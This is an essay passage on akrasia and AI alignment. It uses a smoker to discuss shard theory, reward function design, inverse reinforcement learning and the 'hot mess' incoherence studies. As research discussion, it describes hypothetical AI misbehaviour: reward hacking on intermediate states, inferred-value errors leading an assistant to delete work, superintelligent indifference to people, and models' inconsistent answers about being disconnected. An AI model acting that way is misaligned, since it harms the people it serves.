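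The extra wanting comes in bursts, when the person encounters something she associates with the drug or vividly imagines taking it, and stress makes it stronger. That fits the smoker, who sincerely decides to quit in the morning, when no cigarettes are in sight, but craves one at nine in the evening when she sees the lighter. Nicotine is also a good candidate for wanting without liking, because its effects aren't strongly pleasurable.

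The older explanation is that addicted people take drugs to escape withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is addictive even though withdrawal from it can be mild. They are reviewing their own theory, so they aren't neutral about its rivals, but withdrawal alone doesn't easily explain these facts.

Wanting can even be unconscious. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more, though they said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying the two equally. An economist who inferred their preferences from their choices would be right that something in them favoured cocaine, but it can't have been their judgement, since they thought neither button was better.

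The two accounts of dopamine differ on what would happen if the smoker stopped enjoying cigarettes. If dopamine only signals prediction errors, enough disappointing cigarettes should lower their value and her desire should fade, unless the drug itself keeps the error from shrinking. If Robinson and Berridge are right, the desire could last for years. There is evidence for both. Dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which looks more like motivation than surprise, though Dudhabhate and Costa say that a small change to the learning rule can reproduce the pattern. Dopamine may well both signal prediction errors and produce motivation.

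### Shard theory

These mechanisms explain cravings better than they explain values such as honesty or friendship. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on an AI safety forum, tried to explain both in the same way. They define a value as an influence on a person's decisions that particular contexts activate, and call each such influence a shard. A reward builds shards by strengthening the thoughts that led to it. A baby who enjoys juice becomes more likely to reach for the pouch when she sees it, then learns to crawl towards it, and eventually learns to work out where it might be. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that produced it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This forms a shard that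 leads the person to spend time with her friend when the friend is nearby.

On this view, anything that learned in varied settings will normally have inner conflicts. The smoker might have one shard that formed on balconies and another that formed while she was nursing a father with emphysema. Which one influences her more tonight depends on what she sees and thinks about. The theory predicts that she will choose differently in different places without having changed her mind. It also predicts that values involving plans will lead people to control their surroundings. A person who cares about her health may avoid the street with the sweet shop so that nothing triggers her liking for sweets. People with good self-control do seem to behave like this. Some people also choose fruit for next week but chocolate for now, which fits the theory too. But present bias predicts that as well, so neither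 pattern is strong evidence for shards in particular.

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience and finds it about half right. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. In a 2016 experiment, for instance, people searched for coloured circles, and colours that had previously earned them money caught their attention faster, especially in people who released more dopamine. But conditioning is only one kind of learning. People can also direct their attention deliberately, and most of the ideas behind their long-term plans probably come from imitating and listening to others. The smoker may never have seen anyone die of emphysema and may want to quit because of what she has read. According to the theory, the order of a creature's experiences also matters much more than the structure of its brain, but a dog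 raised with a child's experiences would not develop a child's values.

Also, nobody has said precisely what a shard is or how to find one in a brain. If theorists can add a new shard for anything a person does, shard theory can fit any behavior, like the utility function that gives the smoker a point for every action she takes. The theory rules something out only when theorists specify in advance which contexts should matter.

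Shard theory also doesn't explain which shards belong to the smoker's better judgement. Past rewards produced both her health shard and her smoking shard, so their origin can't show why health is one of her values and smoking is a lapse. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too, since an influence on her decisions isn't more her own just because it is about another influence.

### Drives that steer the learning

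Shard theory explains little about where rewards come from. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, mainly studies this question. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain or to eat when hungry. These drives act as the brain's reward function, which determines what counts as a reward.

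The hard part is explaining how an innate drive can apply to something a person has to learn about, since genes can't contain a description of the smoker's sister, let alone of the sister's disappointment. Byrnes suggests that people are born with rough detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person, and that through learning these detectors come to respond to mere thoughts of people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) focuses on two of the resulting drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when someone you like thinks well of you, and it extends to imagined observers, which gives rise to pride.

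Pride could explain much of the smoker's wish to quit. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something. She might be proud of not smoking because people she admires don't smoke, or because she loves running and thinks of herself as a runner. In both cases, her wish to quit depends on innate drives as much as her appetite for dinner does. Her conflict would then be between two products of reward learning rather than between reason and an animal part of her.

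These social drives depend on what a person thinks as well as what she does. Another Byrnes post, *Reward Function Design*, contrasts them with "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. If the smoker has a secret cigarette and pictures her sister's face, she feels bad even though no one will know. A system that gets only behaviourist rewards has no such reason to avoid misconduct that nobody will detect. Byrnes complained in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that researchers who study the brain for ideas about AI have focused on how rewards change the learner and almost entirely neglected the reward function.

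Byrnes has also worked on when training should stop changing an AI's desires. If rewards keep changing them, the AI will eventually reach situations where the reward no longer matches what its designers intended, and will learn to want the wrong thing. If the changes stop, the AI's concepts will keep shifting as it learns about the world, so a desire to be "helpful" may come to mean something else. People face the same choice on a small scale. Someone who never tries a cigarette because she might get hooked is protecting her present desires from future rewards. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continuing the updates, because that is mostly what happens in people.

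In 2025 he suggested that pausing some updates helps explain why people stay kind when unkindness would benefit them. He now thinks he overstated this. He says that pausing updates produces phobias and caution, whereas kindness depends on the reward function responding to the right thing, such as a belief that others are happy.

### The human case as evidence

In the shard theory series, Turner and Pope study how people acquire values because people are the only general intelligences anyone has observed doing so. Some people care about their friends, strangers or diamonds, so some process must produce these values, even if nobody understands it yet. Turner and Pope recommend that a researcher who wants to build an AI that cares about diamonds first ask how people come to care about them, rather than start from abstract mathematics, which might never work. They want to understand the process,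 and do not argue that AI will probably turn out well because people often do.

People's lapses are usually cited to show that general intelligence doesn't guarantee alignment, and one lapse is enough to show that. But one person who reliably cares about others is enough to show that general intelligence doesn't rule alignment out, however often other people fail. Failure rates do matter to anyone who plans to copy the mechanism that gives people their values, because a faithful copy might include whatever makes a smoker act against their own values.

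Critics of the idea often argue that people treat each other decently partly because they are roughly equal in power and can retaliate. People treat animals much worse, and an AI far more powerful than people might treat them as they treat chickens. Defenders reply that some people do care about animals, at some cost to themselves, and that researchers need to find out what makes them different. They add that the aerodynamic principles that keep birds up also work for aircraft, which can lift far more than any bird. That is a good reason not to dismiss the research in advance, but it doesn't show that the principles behind human kindness also hold at much greater levels of power, and people with unchecked power have often treated others badly.

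In the 2026 notes, Byrnes writes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, and that an AI that could be certain of never being caught would have no such worry. But he also dreads being caught in a lie when the listener wouldn't mind, and he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. He infers that pride in being honest restrains him, rather than fear of disapproval, and that such pride could survive a large difference in power, though only if the drives were set up in the right way. This is one man's introspection about a life among equals, so it is weak evidence about how anyone would behave without equals.

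Evolved drives might also fail to transfer to machines. Byrnes points out that in people they have always come with a human body, culture and pace of life. Detectors that respond to faces and voices could leave an AI indifferent to some people, or make it spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would not copy all the drives anyway, and would leave out spite. Turner and Pope answer that if human values do depend on some special feature of human brains, that would be important to know. This is a fair reason to study people, but it doesn't support any particular AI design. Byrnes is cautious about his own design, and told a reader under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AI with general intelligence.

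### Are people misaligned with evolution?

Pessimists about AI often argue from the mismatch between what natural selection favoured and what people want. Their usual example is that people use contraception even though selection favoured reproduction. This shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce an intelligent creature that wants others. Developers do something similar when they repeatedly adjust a neural network towards whatever scores well in training. The resulting system may want things that merely accompanied high scores, and pursue them once it has options it never had in training.

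It makes sense to call people misaligned with evolution if the target is genetic fitness, although evolution has no wishes. But contraception illustrates only one kind of mismatch. A couple who use it are still doing what their innate drives reward, but those drives don't match genetic fitness. In AI terms, the reward function was a poor stand-in for the goal. Someone who refuses heroin shows a mismatch between reward and her own values. She would find the drug intensely rewarding, but she doesn't want to become a person who craves it, so she isn't simply pursuing reward. A developer worried about the first mismatch needs a better reward function, while one worried about the second needs to know what the system has come to value during training, which may be better or worse than the reward.

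Turner and Pope think the comparison with evolution is mostly irrelevant, and Pope called one post in the series "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI". Evolution affected people's values only indirectly, through genes that shaped their drives and way of learning, and each person's values then formed over a lifetime. Developers directly adjust the network that makes the decisions, so training resembles a childhood more than natural selection. But part of the warning still applies, because someone has to choose the rewards, and evolution set those for people.

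Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, objects that AI systems are unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. Today's language models first learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to shape how they behave. This makes those concepts more likely to play a part in what the models end up wanting.

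Carlsmith acknowledges that a head start in understanding human concepts doesn't make it certain that an AI will value what we do, because a system can understand honesty without caring about it. The smoker has had the concept of health since she was small, and she came to care about it, but she lacks consistent control over her behaviour. An AI might fail to care about a value or fail to act on it consistently, and the head start helps mainly with the first problem.

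Carlsmith also thinks it plausible that AI motives will turn out strange despite this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that he is answering, argues that such strangeness would be fatal, because a superintelligence that pursued even slightly wrong goals as hard as it could would leave little that people value. Carlsmith largely accepts this for an AI with long-term goals of its own. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that these can tolerate more error. An image classifier, for example, can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make. The comparison is limited because a capable agent with other aims might look for situations where its mistakes serve those aims, which a classifier doesn't do.

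## Inferring a person's values from behaviour that fails them

A developer who wants an AI to serve the smoker has to find out what she values. Nobody can write all of that down, so many researchers try to infer it from what people do. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. In 2000, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for studying the inverse problem. This work might help explain how people and animals learn, and it could provide a reward function for a machine that has to do well at the same task.

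People don't always take the best option, so researchers usually assume that they take better options more often. The standard formula, called Boltzmann rationality, is

P(a) = e^(λV(a)) / Σ e^(λV(b)).

Here V(a) is how good option a is by the person's own reward function, including later consequences, and the sum runs over all her options b. The number λ measures how reliably she picks the better ones. If λ is 0, she chooses at random, and as λ grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best. If λ is 1 and smoking is worth 1 unit more to the smoker than abstaining, she will smoke on e/(e + 1), or 73%, of evenings. An observer who sees her smoke on nine evenings out of ten runs the calculation backwards and infers that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than abstaining.

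The formula treats an occasional slip as noise, but it implies that people prefer whatever they do most of the time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well without identifying what they value. A good fit doesn't show that the model has found the person's values, because almost any behaviour looks noisily rational under some reward function, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this function need not be the person's own.

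Some ambiguity remains even when the formula is right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, roughly, an observer can't detect a bonus for entering a situation if the person loses it on leaving. If the smoker gained 3 units by stepping onto her balcony and lost 3 by going back in, she would act just as she does now. This ambiguity is mostly harmless because it doesn't change which option is best for her.

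### One cigarette, three explanations

The ambiguity gets much worse once we allow for systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into behaviour and includes all of her biases. Together, p and R explain her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is what she would do in every possible situation. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

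Here are three explanations of the smoker's evening. The present-biased one uses the same figures as before, with the harm arriving the next day:

| | Pleasure | Harm | How she chooses | Plan the day before | That evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of smoking | 6 | −5 | Counts everything in full and takes the best option | Smoke | Smokes |
| Present-biased lover of health | 6 | −10 | Halves what isn't immediate and takes the best option | Abstain | Smokes |
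| Perverse planner | −6 | 10 | Halves what isn't immediate and takes the worst option | Abstain | Smokes |

An observer who heard the smoker resolve to quit might rule out the rational lover of smoking. But he could keep that explanation by supposing that she enjoys announcing resolutions, which is close to what Caplan says about alcoholics who express regret. The perverse planner fits the resolution without any extra assumption. She hates the pleasure, would love to damage her lungs and always takes the option she rates lower, so she does exactly what the present-biased lover of health does on both days. No further observation could tell the two apart, because reversing the values and reversing the planner cancel each other out in every situation.

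This could have serious consequences if an AI acted on what it inferred. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, whatever the AI does, its conduct would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function it can't rule out.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Nobody believes in the perverse smoker. A natural reply is that she is a needlessly complicated hypothesis, and that scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. By that measure the perverse explanation is barely more complex than the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Some other absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

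- a planner that always produces the smoker's actual behaviour, with a reward function that scores everything 0;
- a planner that takes whatever scores highest right now, with a reward function that gives her a point for whatever she actually does;
- the same greedy planner and reward function with both signs reversed.

Any explanation of her behaviour can be used to generate it, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. These three are barely more complex than that. A sensible explanation has to contain more, such as how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. People show some biases more strongly about chocolate than about wine, for instance.

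Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum complexity, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex. Their evidence is that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple method for explaining behaviour despite centuries of trying. Even if the conjecture were false, the perverse explanation would still be about as complex as the sensible one.

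Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and an AI would also need some to infer what people want.

The theorem still stands, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* as a reason why human values are hard to specify. They then ask how much a small mistake could matter. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains collide. If the AI is powerful enough to get whatever it scores highest, it will choose the collision. The example shows that an AI could be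 right about nearly everything and still be disastrous, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such an error.

### Assuming a bias or learning it

Evans and colleagues write the normative assumptions into the program by hand. Their simulated people walk around a small town looking for lunch and divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. This hyperbolic discounting, like present bias, makes them reverse their plans. A naive walker, who doesn't foresee the reversal, sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

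In one test, a person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and takes a longer route to a café once. A program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she prefers doughnuts. A program that allowed for temptation gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed that she does. Both figures are close to an even split, so they are only weak support for the second program. The judges also presumably relied on much the same normative assumptions as that program, so their agreement doesn't show that either was right. Evans and colleagues themselves call for another standard.

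Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that assumed she was present-biased might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

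Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people, including rational, short-sighted and overconfident ones, who moved around grids with rewards on a few squares. They then trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. Because of the theorem, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that each person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what she wanted in some tasks. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an AI would collect if it acted on what it had inferred.

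| Method | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume people are perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 86% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner and rewards with no such help | 3% |

The failure in the last row is what we would expect from the theorem. More surprisingly, the method in that row was usually the best at predicting what people would do in new grids. It predicted 72% of the rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the method that started from a rational planner. An AI could therefore predict the smoker's behaviour very well without knowing what she wants.

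Learning the planner also reduces the reward collected, because neural networks plan imprecisely. When people were rational, an exact planner collected 98% of the reward and learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, at least with the networks of 2019.

### When a lapse is informative

An observer can learn more about a person's values from her mistakes than from perfect conduct. Suppose a cigarette does 10 units of later harm. A smoker with no present bias would abstain whether the pleasure was worth 2 units or 9, so her abstaining reveals little. A present-biased smoker who halves the value of anything that isn't immediate smokes only if the pleasure is worth more than 5. If she resolved the day before not to smoke, the pleasure is worth less than 10. An observer who sees her resolve to abstain and then smoke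 can therefore infer that the pleasure is worth between 5 and 10, but only if he already knows about the halving.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality. Seven of them, at some strength, made a person's rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality did, provided the observer knew the bias. In a driving task, the observer had to work out which of four sets of preferences a driver had. A far-sighted driver merged much the same way with all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed would swerve off the road to overtake, and watching such drivers gave the observer about half the information needed.

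But when Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality instead of the true bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guesses about the person's values. The observer often did well enough when it knew the type of bias but not its exact strength.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reached a similarly hopeful result for people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. Under certain conditions, an observer can learn exactly how these people weigh one kind of mistake against the other, even if their decisions aren't optimal.

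The result for hyperbolic discounters is less encouraging. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to work out the best course of action for them, even when the observer knows how they discount. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' result, because their basic simulations gave the observer a list of only 64 possible reward functions, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. A short list, which someone has to draw up beforehand, makes the right reward function much easier to identify.

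### People who are learning or misremembering

Some mistakes go away with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best for her, but not how much better it is. A simple way to identify the best option is to assume it is whatever she chose last. If her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can also learn how much better some options are than others.

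This approach would fail for the smoker because it depends on lapses becoming rarer. After she had smoked every night for thirty years, the rule that her latest choice is best would still imply that she should smoke.

Other mistakes come from how people perceive results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who keeps choosing among options and learning which ones work. Suppose a brand of nicotine gum stops the smoker's cravings 40% of the time, but she remembers half of its failures as successes. She will think it works 70% of the time and choose exactly as someone with an accurate memory would if it did, so nobody can tell from their choices which of them is misremembering.

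An observer who can interfere may do better. With confirmation bias, people discount failures more heavily the more they already believe in something. If the observer secretly made the gum fail many times in a row, an unbiased user would give up on it, but a strongly convinced user with this bias would probably carry on. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can identify the bias with as little error as the observer likes, though it can fail when the bias is fixed, as in the example of the gum. The test doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer starts with only two candidate planners to choose between. The test also requires deliberately letting the smoker down, which she might reasonably resent.

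### Mistaking means for ends

An observer can also misread people's values when they choose sensibly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

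Common methods of learning rewards confuse what people value for itself with what they value for what it leads to. When people choose the better of two short clips of behaviour, they also consider where each clip leads, but these methods assume they judge only what happens within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with later consequences in mind, the learned reward for a state is effectively its whole value, including everything it makes possible later. A step towards a goal then earns reward even if the goal never follows.

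To show how bad this can be, they describe an AI that moves between three places. It starts in a waiting area, where it earns nothing and has a 1% chance of leaving at each step. It then reaches a middle place, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step. From there it can go on to a goal worth 100 units before returning to the waiting area. If it always heads for the goal, it averages about 0.97 units per step. But suppose the learned reward function gives the middle place 5 units because it leads to the goal. Staying there then appears to earn 5 units per step, while going on to the goal appears to average only about 1. The AI therefore stays in the middle and actually loses 1 unit per step, the worst possible result.

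This theorem covers only the three-place example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an AI can rarely return to a goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. In an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an AI trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A hypothetical AI therapist might repeatedly get a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to go one minute without washing his hands, and never help him recover.

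A possible remedy is to represent why people value things. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes that the value of an outcome to a person is its value in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. An AI could then infer values that nobody has ever acted on. For example, most people have never had a scorpion in their bedroom, but we can easily predict that they wouldn't want one, because they care about not being hurt. If the smoker goes outside to smoke mainly because she meets a friend there, an AI with this model could suggest that they meet for coffee instead.

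A model used to infer a person's values from their behaviour has to include their beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The answer depends on which of a person's wishes should count, and we can't settle that by improving the inference.

### What else could an observer use?

If an observer asks the smoker and she says every morning that she regrets the cigarette, that seems to favour the present-biased explanation, but only if she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change even with the order of the questions. Chan and colleagues used simulated people for the same reason. If experimenters were wrong about the biases that affect what people report, comparing inferred values with those reports wouldn't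 reveal the error.

A smoker's deposit contract is harder to fake. But an observer who treats it as evidence of her values still has to assume that she signed it to restrain herself, and that what she wants when no cigarette is near represents her better than what she wants when she is tempted at nine in the evening. When a person gives up less to restrain herself, her behaviour has more possible explanations. For example, some people who saw a walker avoid a doughnut shop thought she had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed.

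Knowing the smoker's second-order desires, such as her wish not to want cigarettes, would help an observer tell which of her other desires she endorses. But he can learn about second-order desires only from what she says and does, so he needs the same assumptions again. He must also assume that second-order desires have special authority, which Watson disputed.

Another option is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but he has been playing as if his are stronger, and she stays in the hand. She may want his money and trust her cards, or she may be attracted to him, want him to win and trust that his confidence is justified. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could find out which by reading the code, provided the labels in it mean what they seem to mean. For a human Alice, somebody would first have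 to work out which brain activity represents winning, the same issue that the brain scans of dieters raised.

These sources are each useful, and more convincing together. If the smoker expresses regret, signs a contract and wears nicotine patches, the perverse explanation still fits the behaviour, but only an observer with very odd normative assumptions would take it seriously.

### Hard to find doesn't mean absent

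The theorem can still be true if people have definite values that something could be aligned with. If you know only that two numbers add up to ten, you can't work out what they are, but they may still be definite numbers. In the poker example, Alice makes the same move whether she wants money or wants Bob, but there is still a fact about which she wants.

The theorem also applies to all behaviour, however sensible. A chess program's moves are consistent with a goal of losing and a planner that picks the worst moves for that goal, even though its code scores a win above a loss. The behaviour of a smoker who resolved to quit and never smoked again is as open to a perverse reading as that of one who lapses every night. So if the theorem did show that people have no values, it would show this about people with perfect self-control as well as people who lapse.

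A sceptic could still argue that nothing in a person's head corresponds to that line of code. People give unstable answers about who should get a kidney, which supports the sceptic's view for the hardest choices but not for the easy ones.

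## Do AI models become more consistent as they grow more capable?

We have to compare more and less capable minds to find out whether the more capable ones are more consistent, because theorems about coherence can't settle the question. Sohl-Dickstein collected some comparisons in 2023 to test what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He had both people and language models in mind. When a language model did something unexpected, its behaviour was badly thought out and could change with slightly different wording or another random seed. The model almost never seemed to be pursuing some other goal.

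He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entries in all, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human organisations. Five then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence (one person took two of these roles). Nobody ranked both qualities, and he didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. At the same level of judged intelligence, the AI models were judged far less coherent than the living creatures.

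A survey like this records its respondents' impressions. These raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same quality. The question described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains what the entity does, how well its behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on a later critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that an entity can do well on one of these and badly on another. A thermostat does well on the first because it has only one thing to do. A woman with a job, three children and a choir does badly on it, even if she never undermines herself. The smoker fails on the third because she breaks her morning resolution by the evening. The raters may have judged clever creatures less coherent mainly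 because they want more things.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and said crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because observers understand less of what they do. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thought the survey too weak to support much and preferred to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein had partly accounted for influence by suggesting that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3, effective capability still rises from 8 to 30.

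### Splitting an error in two

It is awkward to test people for consistency, because they remember their earlier answers and change between sessions. Researchers can put the same question to an AI model thirty times from the same starting point. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this in order to replace the survey's opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of them. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

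error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

The same arithmetic works for two smokers who have each decided to smoke nothing. Their error is the average of the squared number of cigarettes:

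| Cigarettes on four evenings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The two have the same total error, but the smoker who breaks her resolution every night scores as perfectly consistent. Akrasia can be completely regular, so an agent with low error-incoherence may still act against its own judgement.

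Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by adding up the variance and dividing it by the total error. The result is easiest to interpret on tests that a model either passes or fails. If the model fails a test with probability p, the error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p, the chance of passing. Across many tests, it is in effect the chance that a model that has just failed one would pass it on another attempt.

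### What the models did

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. They gave the models graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, which checks each repair with automatic tests. They also asked questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected, where the safe answer had already been labelled. They collected at least 30 attempts per question. On the science and general knowledge questions, they let the leading models give a probability for each option, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

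On all these tests, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Long reasoning usually means a hard question, but difficulty doesn't fully explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. One commenter called the result trivially obvious, since harder tasks produce more slips and there is no reason to expect them to produce more consistent misbehaviour. Hägele and colleagues, however, divided the attempts at each science question or software problem at the median length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although their average scores were about the same. Both halves contain the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference.

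Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the scatter. When the researchers turned up the setting that tells a model how much to reason, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps losing track of a problem makes a model reason for unusually long and also increases the scatter.

Size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors on easy questions were more consistent, possibly because larger models stop making occasional slips there, leaving mostly questions they consistently get wrong. On the hardest questions, their errors were less consistent, though that trend was noisy. In Google's Gemma 3 family, errors became more consistent with size in four of the five difficulty groups and slightly less consistent in the hardest. In Meta's Llama 3 family, errors did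 not become less consistent with size even on the hardest questions.

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". The critique calls this selective because consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the paper's authors replied that the conclusion depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three main comparisons. But one of those two is the 2023 survey, which didn't measure any model's errors.

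The other is an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then ran on its own for 2,048 steps. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, and they infer from this that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. The critique's objection is that the small networks showed no sign of having a different objective. They lost the route and stalled, and stalling in the wrong place counts as bias. This seems right, and it applies to the exam questions too. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question thirty times, it has probably misunderstood some chemistry, and there is little reason to think it was aiming for something other than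 the right answer.

Averaging several answers made errors more consistent, as expected from statistics. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while bias stayed the same. If the second smoker's figures described a model, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 3 to 0.3 and leave the squared bias at 1, so error-incoherence would drop from 0.75 to 0.23. Averaging is less useful for a model that takes actions. The model can compare ten plans before it starts, but it can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a customer's database.

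### What the ratio leaves out

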